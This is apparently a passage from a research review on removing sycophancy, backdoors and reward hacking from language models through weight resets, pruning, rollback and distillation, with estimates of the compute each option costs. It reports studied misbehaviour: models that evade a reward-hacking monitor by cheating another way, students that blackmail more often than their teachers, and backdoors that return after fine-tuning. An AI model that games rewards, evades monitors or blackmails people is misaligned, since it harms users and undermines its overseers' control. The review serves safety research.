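So transfer can occur without a shared initialization, which researchers had thought was necessary, but it was far weaker without one in these models. In OLMo models with a billion weights, the median increase was 9.6 points between copies of the same pretrained model and 2 to 3.5 points otherwise. Sharing just the initialization gave no advantage. The most exposed student is therefore one that shares the teacher's pretrained weights.

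In the Pythia models, much of the signal came from how often the teacher chose each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies, the lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears if the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training. However, Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated every weight without LoRA. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through a series of students that each taught the next, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly, so several rounds of distillation may not be enough to remove it. Most of this research concerns harmless preferences in small models, such as a liking for owls, and sycophancy may spread more or less easily.

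### How much damage breaks the link

A base model trained on a newer model's answers is the most exposed kind of student when the newer model was built from that same base. Rolling back further would help only if the developer went back very far, which would mean redoing much of the pretraining. When Tang and colleagues trained Pythia checkpoints on a late teacher's probabilities, a checkpoint from step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost none of the preference, but checkpoints from step 8,000 onward did acquire it. When they used number lists instead, much later checkpoints still resisted, in some cases past the halfway point of pretraining.

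A full reset breaks the shared starting point, so it should greatly weaken subliminal transfer through text. It gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, as in UNDO. There, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's weights, seemingly mainly because the probabilities reveal the preference directly. A teacher that likes bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text that never mentions one. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the training sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained when a Pythia model taught a larger one. A developer can't filter out sycophancy this way, because the tokens that express it can't be listed.

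Shrink and perturb falls between rollback and a full reset. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the theory predicts transfer whenever the student starts close enough to the teacher, but a developer would have to measure how close is close enough.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report the closest measurement in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong for a two-billion-weight Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong for Llama 8B. They suggest that noise creates more accidental links, which the two models then share. Noise alone therefore doesn't prevent transfer, and protection should depend on whether the student's weights differ from the teacher's.

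UNDO adds noise only to the student, but not much. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the noise is about 15 percent as large as what remains of the old weights, if the fresh random values are as large as the old weights were. Hadley and Gultepe used a similar amount for Llama, and the model could still follow instructions. Shrinking also keeps the weights in the same proportions to one another, so many accidental links may remain. No research group appears to have damaged only the student by varying amounts and measured how much of a trait it picks up, so a light shrink and perturb is not known to protect against subliminal learning.

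### Using the student to test the teacher

A trait that survives distillation could also expose a problem in the teacher. In *Incriminating misaligned AI models via distillation*, Pan (2026) proposed using distillation to gather evidence that a suspect model is misaligned. Redwood Research developed the argument a month later in *The distillation double bind*. If the student inherits the misalignment, it may be easier to catch than the teacher, presumably because a less capable model is worse at hiding misalignment. If the student doesn't inherit it, the developer may have a capable and harmless replacement.

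One reader asked whether a well-behaved teacher could produce a misaligned student by accident, which would make the evidence misleading. The reply was that this seems unlikely, but the experiments on inherited traits give some reason for caution, since students in Google DeepMind's tests blackmailed more often than their teachers did. The opposite error is also possible, because a Gemma model that blackmails almost every time produced one student that did so in 26 percent of runs and another that almost never did. A well-behaved student therefore doesn't show that its teacher is well-behaved, and a developer who wants to use the student as a replacement still has to test it separately.

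### Training only the parts tied to sycophancy

No one appears to have published an experiment that resets weights to reduce sycophancy and then repairs the model. The closest evidence comes from studies that locate the parts of a model responsible for sycophancy and train or disable only those parts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied what happens when a user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, wrongly apologized almost every time and switched to a wrong answer 81 percent of the time. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced a single head's output with the output it produced when the user agreed, then measured how much less likely an apology became. About 4 percent of the heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling these heads one after another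 reduced the rate of apologies from 100 to 18 percent.

They then trained only the top 64 heads, about 1 percent of the weights, on conversations in which the model keeps its correct answers and corrects its wrong ones:

| Llama-2-13B | Untreated | Train all weights | Train 64 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a correct answer when challenged | 19% | 84% | 87% |
| Does not apologize for a correct answer | 0% | 62% | 72% |
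| Grade-school math problems solved | 34% | 25% | 35% |
| Coding problems solved | 23% | 18% | 21% |

Training only the selected heads worked slightly better than training everything and did much less harm to other abilities. But the choice of heads mattered less than this comparison suggests. When 64 randomly chosen heads were trained instead, the model kept its correct answers 74 percent of the time on average, though results varied more. LoRA training across the whole network reached 80 percent without hurting math.

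The treatment was also narrow. It taught Llama-2-13B to withstand one kind of challenge but barely changed how often the model agreed with users' opinions. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the model sided with the user's stated opinion 83 percent of the time before the treatment and 81 percent after it.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated this method on another model, training 32 of its 576 heads. Sycophancy fell from 24 to 3 percent on one test and from 27 to 19 percent on another, though the second drop could be due to chance. The researchers also set heads to zero without any training. On a scale where 1 means the model fully favors the sycophantic response, the model scored 0.43 with the selected heads zeroed and 0.59 with 32 random heads zeroed. Zeroing the selected heads therefore had some effect, but much of the preference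 remained.

### Keeping the ability to change its mind

Sycophancy shares weights with the useful ability to accept claims from reliable sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) selected 1,000 weights to prune to suppress sycophancy, and found that intervening on them also changed how the model updates its answers based on information in the prompt. About a third of these weights were also selected when the researchers looked for weights that make a model accept claims from reliable sources. Repeated sycophancy selections using different examples overlapped by 70 to 85 percent, so the two sets are distinct but closely related.

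A model that ignores its users is a bad assistant, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable. After a reset, the developer has to teach the model to accept good corrections again. If the repair data doesn't distinguish good reasons from insistence, the model may also relearn to give in to insistence.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) offer one way to make the distinction, though they continued training without a reset. They reward resisting social pressure and responding to evidence separately, because a single reward mixes up the two failures. Across five base models, the training reduced every kind of sycophancy they measured. It also reduced by up to 17 percentage points a kind that was not in the training data, where the user suggests an answer in advance. The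 improvement extended further beyond the training data than it did with pinpoint tuning, and the same rewards could be used to repair a model after a reset.

### Sending reward hacks to disposable weights

Gradient routing can confine a disposition to disposable weights, much as it can confine knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduces a version called GRAFT, which freezes the original weights and adds two groups of new neurons to every layer, one of them disposable. An automated monitor flags reward hacking attempts during training. Only the disposable group learns from flagged attempts, while both groups learn from everything else. The developer deletes the disposable group at the end of training.

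The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with the *Countdown-Code* puzzle and a monitor that could recognize only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalized the cheating the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat in another way, on about 26 percent of attempts. With GRAFT, the monitor did not affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to evade it. The model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts during training, but almost never after the deletion. The share of puzzles it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

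GRAFT could also make repair data safer when a developer can't filter it properly. In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, the researchers left all the hacks in the training data and labeled only a fifth of them. After they deleted the disposable neurons, the model hacked no tasks even when told to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30 percent. Both models solved the same number of tasks. However, the researchers did only one training run per method, and in other tests, models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a simple penalty. GRAFT can also fail if the hacks that the monitor catches have too little in common with those it misses.

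## What a reset costs in compute and capability

Resetting weights takes almost no computation. The repair training that follows takes much more, and it may not restore all of the model's abilities. Most of the evidence on both the computation and the lost abilities comes from research on making models smaller or larger, rather than on removing unwanted behavior.

### Estimating the compute

A language model performs about two operations per weight to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer also works backward through the network to calculate the gradients, which takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

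training operations = 6 × weights × tokens

In distillation, the teacher processes every token too but doesn't learn from it, which adds 2 operations per teacher weight. If teacher and student are the same size, as in UNDO, then

distillation operations = 8 × weights × tokens

This way of counting follows *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). The paper itself uses a more exact formula, because the simple one is inaccurate for small models that process long texts.

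The number of weights cancels out when a developer compares a repair by distillation with the original pretraining:

share of original compute = 4/3 × repair tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

The largest model on which Lee and colleagues tried UNDO was Gemma-2-2B. Google DeepMind's report on the model, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists 590 million embedding weights and 2.02 billion others, about 2.6 billion in total. The embeddings count in full because the model also uses them as its output layer. Pretraining took 2 trillion tokens, and the repair took 300 million.

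| | Tokens | Operations | Share of original compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pretraining | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 100% |
| Repair by Lee and colleagues | 300 million | 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.02% |
| Repair with 20% of the pretraining tokens | 400 billion | 8.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 27% |
| Repair with 35% | 700 billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 47% |
| Repair with half | 1 trillion | 2.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 67% |
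| Repair with all of them | 2 trillion | 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 133% |

The rows for 20 and 35 percent show what Gemma would need if it recovered from damage of α = 0.6 as the small arithmetic and language models did. The 300-million-token repair took less than 0.02 percent of the original compute, because Google trained Gemma-2-2B by distillation, which also required running a larger teacher model. If that teacher had 7 billion weights, like one the Gemma team used in a smaller test, the original run took almost twice as many operations as it would have without a teacher, and the repair took about 0.01 percent of that total.

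Each UNDO run on Gemma took around 7 hours on a single H200, an Nvidia chip for AI training. At that speed, a repair with half the pretraining tokens would take about 2.7 years on the same chip. A large AI company could easily do this by using many chips at once, but few academic groups could.

A repair that uses more than three quarters of the pretraining tokens takes more compute than ordinary pretraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO's strongest setting takes 60 to 80 percent of the compute for training on filtered data, but they measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the teacher's work. If each step covered the same amount of text, counting that work raises the figure to between 80 and 107 percent, so the strongest setting might save little or no compute. It would still save the work of labeling all the pretraining data.

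A developer who wants to try several amounts of damage can store the teacher's outputs and reuse them, which reduces each later attempt to 6 operations per weight per token. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a student learns more from an existing teacher than from ordinary text only up to a certain amount of training, which is higher for larger students. In a long repair, the developer might therefore do better to switch from distillation to ordinary text at some point, but would then have to filter out the unwanted material, which the teacher's outputs had kept from the student.

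### Layers that a network can do without

A repair can be short if the reset layers had contributed little. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, looked for such layers in image classifiers. They reset one layer of a trained network at a time, either to the exact random values it had before training or to new random values, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining. They called a layer "ambient" if resetting it barely changed accuracy and "critical" if accuracy collapsed.

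In a simple network trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's values with new random ones reduced the network to guessing. Restoring a layer's original starting values did serious harm only in the first layer. Presumably the rest of the network had adapted to each layer's starting values during training. A developer who keeps a copy of the untrained network could therefore make some resets less damaging.

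Many modern networks, including transformers, are built so that each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

output = input + what the layer adds

If a layer adds little, most of the signal gets through even when the layer is full of random numbers. In image classifiers of this kind, Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that many layers tolerated both sorts of reset. The exceptions were mostly at the points where the network changes the size of its internal representation, so that the input can't pass straight through. The table leaves those layers out and gives the share of images the networks got wrong:

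| | Intact network | One block of layers returned to its starting values (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 152 layers | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 31.7% | 32.4% |

Deeper networks lost less capability, and the harder task left fewer layers that could be reset without much damage. The damage also adds up across layers. Resetting all the ambient layers of the 152-layer network together worked badly, but resetting a more carefully chosen set of about half the network's layers worked much better.

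Speech recognition models show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021), larger models had more layers that tolerated new random values, and the difference between these layers and the sensitive ones became clear only late in training.

These results are of limited help for removing unwanted behavior. A layer that a network can do without holds little that it needs for ordinary inputs, but it may hold just as little of the unwanted behavior. Resetting it would then do little damage but leave the unwanted behavior in place. A backdoor could be an exception if it used capacity the network doesn't use for ordinary inputs, but neither group tested for one.

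### Deleting layers from language models

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted whole layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. In a transformer, deleting a layer has the same immediate effect as resetting it so that it adds nothing to its input. But a reset layer can learn again during the repair, so a model should recover from a reset at least as well as from a deletion if the repair is long enough.

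To choose the layers, they measured how much each group of neighboring layers changed the activations passing through it, and deleted the group that changed them least. They then "healed" the model with a form of LoRA training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Scores on MMLU stayed close to the original up to a certain point and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing:

| Models | Share of layers deleted before the collapse |
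| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 45 to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

The healing made only a modest difference to these scores. It mattered much more when Gromov and colleagues skipped the measurements and deleted the deepest layers, always keeping the last one. This badly damaged the models without healing, but with healing they did almost as well as models whose layers had been chosen by measurement. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) later compared ways of choosing layers in Llama-3-8B. After healing, two of the methods did about equally well with a quarter of the layers removed, but one of the two was consistently better with half removed.

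By contrast, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 0.55 to 0.37 after Lee and colleagues shrank its weights by 35 percent and repaired it with about as many tokens. This may be partly because Gemma-2-2B is smaller than any model in the table. The location of the damage probably matters too. Gromov's group removed the layers that contributed least, whereas shrink and perturb also damages the early layers that all the later ones depend on.

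NVIDIA combined pruning, which removes parts of a network, with a longer repair by distillation. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), its researchers cut a model from 15 billion weights to 8 billion, then repaired it using one fortieth as many tokens as an earlier NVIDIA model of that size had needed. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, reports that the repair takes less than 3 percent of the original pretraining data. With a 15-billion-weight teacher and an 8-billion-weight student, that comes to slightly under 3 percent of the original compute.

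NVIDIA's researchers advise narrowing the layers of models up to this size instead of deleting whole layers. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), they cut Llama 3.1 8B to about four billion weights, once with each method, and the model with narrower layers was more accurate overall. A reset of the least important neurons in every layer may therefore be easier to repair than a reset of entire layers.

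### Abilities that recover last

Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can recover while other abilities remain damaged. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B got worse at grade-school math problems as soon as they deleted any layers, even though its MMLU score hardly changed.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned them on answers from the original models. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 percent on tests where it had to write out an answer, such as math, coding and summarizing.

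They then made recovery as easy as they could by updating all the weights and training on the same kind of math problem as in the test. Llama's score had fallen from 79 percent to 1 percent after the deletion, and the repair brought it back to 52 percent at best. Qwen's score fell from 89 percent to 2 percent and recovered to 65 percent. Mistral's score, originally 46 percent, recovered to only 11 percent.

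Some of the remaining mistakes were basic. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly and then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364. To test arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models problems like (7 + 5) − 6, which have single-digit answers. Average accuracy across three models fell from 72.5 percent to 29 percent after pruning and recovered to 51 percent after repair. The repaired models also wrote code with undefined variables and unbalanced parentheses.

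A much longer repair did not fully restore another model's math ability. NVIDIA had deleted half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the remaining layers by distillation on about 94 billion tokens, some 300 times as many as in the Gemma repair. After further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, the model solved 24 percent of the grade-school problems, about half as many as the original, and still did poorly at single-digit arithmetic. But this model was missing half its layers, and NVIDIA reported better results for a version with more training on math and code. A reset would leave all the layers in place to retrain, so the recovery might be more complete, but nobody seems to have measured it.

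Average error can hide this kind of damage because the damage falls on relatively few tokens, but a single wrong digit can spoil a whole calculation. In *ReCal* (2026), the 20 percent of tokens most affected by pruning accounted for more than 80 percent of the total damage, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The average divergence on those tokens was 2.11 after pruning and still 0.63 after the best repair.

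The best repair in that comparison was on-policy distillation, in which the damaged model writes its own answers and is trained to match the original model's probabilities at each token. This takes more compute because the damaged model has to generate the text first. *ShortOPD* (2026) used it on a pruned Qwen model with four billion weights and restored about two thirds of the original's score on eight kinds of writing task, far more than ordinary fine-tuning or distillation did.

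However, when they left math or code out of the prompts, the model recovered much less of that ability. UNDO relies on this effect to keep an unwanted ability from returning, but a useful ability that the developer forgets to include may also stay lost. A developer who checks only multiple-choice scores may not notice the loss.

### Shrinking weights in larger language models

Apart from the UNDO test on Gemma, the largest experiments with shrink and perturb in language models seem to address a different problem, starting the training of a large model from a smaller one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of a trained model into a wider network and set the remaining weights to zero. They then shrank the copied weights to 40 percent of their size (α = 0.6) and added noise to all the weights. Their largest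 models had 1.2 billion weights.

The enlarged models returned to the small model's error rate within a few steps and then learned faster than models that started from random weights. The method was most reliable when it roughly doubled the number of weights. The advantage was clearest in training runs of up to about 20 tokens per weight and shrank in longer runs, where starting from random weights could eventually be better.

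*Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the group on models of up to 120 million weights, notes that an enlarged model starts with a lower error than a randomly initialized one but loses some of the small model's abilities. Relearning them takes more training when the small model was very good.

Even at 40 percent of their original size, the old weights retain enough to speed up learning, so retraining after a reset takes less compute. They may also retain enough of a backdoor to speed up its return, which would make the reset less effective at removing it.

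The results also suggest that the repair of Gemma was far too short. It used about 0.1 tokens per weight, while Mallik and colleagues trained on 10 to 30. Training Gemma on 20 tokens per weight would take about 52 billion tokens and 3.5 percent of the original compute. Even this might not be enough, since Google pretrained the model on about 765 tokens per weight, and some of its abilities may depend on that much text.

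Noise was necessary when enlarging a model. In one test, the final error was 2.76 without noise and between 2.46 and 2.50 with every amount of noise tested. If all the weights leading into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are also zero, so training never changes them. A neuron that a developer resets entirely to zero would therefore stay at zero. Adding some random noise would let training change the neuron during the repair, so the model could use it again.

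Two studies also tested shrink and perturb on models that stay the same size and receive new data, though neither aimed to make a model forget anything. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), an image classifier learned faster and reached higher accuracy with shrink and perturb than with plain continued training or a fresh start. In *CoPeP* (2026), which tested language models for protein sequences, the method also beat plain continued training.

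### What a rollback costs

Repeating ordinary training after a rollback takes 6 operations per weight per token, since there is no teacher model to run. Reinforcement learning takes more because the model also has to generate the attempts it trains on.

The total depends on how far back the developer goes. Olmo 3 had 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training, so going back to the base model would mean repeating about 16 percent of the schedule. If the problem began halfway through pretraining, the developer would have to repeat more than half of the schedule.

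Before repeating any training, the developer has to find the cause of the behavior and fix it. If the cause is bad data, someone has to identify the examples and replace them. In reinforcement learning, the cause may be in the environments, which are the tasks and the programs that score them. A model that learned to cheat because a scoring program accepted fake solutions will probably learn to cheat again unless someone repairs the program, and there may be thousands of such tasks. People do most of this work, and no developer seems to have published what it costs.

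Finding the cause can also multiply the compute needed. If the Olmo 3 developers suspected five changes to their post-training and tested each with a full 9-day run, the tests would take 45 days on the same hardware, almost as long as pretraining. Shorter runs would use less compute but might miss a behavior that develops late.

A developer can avoid repeating much of the reinforcement learning by training the earlier checkpoint on the later model's solutions, as Microsoft did with MAI-Thinking-1.

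### Comparing the options

The table lists the options roughly from mildest to most drastic and gives compute as a share of pretraining compute. "Images" marks results only from image classifiers, and "small models" means language models with 100 to 300 million weights.

| Intervention | Compute | Ability lost after repair | Strength of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued fine-tuning | Usually well below 1% | Almost none, up to more than 20% of the math score | Often only suppression; backdoors came back in Llama models |
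| Reset of the output layer | Images: a short fine-tuning run. Language models: no data | Images: 0 to 5 points of accuracy. Language models: no data | Images: unreliable, and the backdoor came back even after Feature Shift Tuning. Language models: no data |
| Reset of selected neurons or weights | Images: a short fine-tuning run. Language models: no data | Images: about the same as with fine-tuning. One Llama model: somewhat more than with RMU | Images: about 2% attack success, but no relearning test. One Llama model: lasted better than RMU |
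| Shrink and perturb | Small models: 27 to 47% at α = 0.6. Gemma: 0.02% at α = 0.25 | Small models: about 5%. Gemma: MMLU fell from 0.55 to 0.49 | Small models: strong, and stronger with more damage. Gemma: modest |
| Rollback | The discarded training, plus the search for the cause | Should be none if the repeated training goes well. Large language models: no data | Should be complete if the behavior began later and the cause is fixed. Large language models: no data |
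| Full restart | 100%, or about 133% by distillation | Should be none after enough training | Small models: close to never having had the ability. Large language models: no data |
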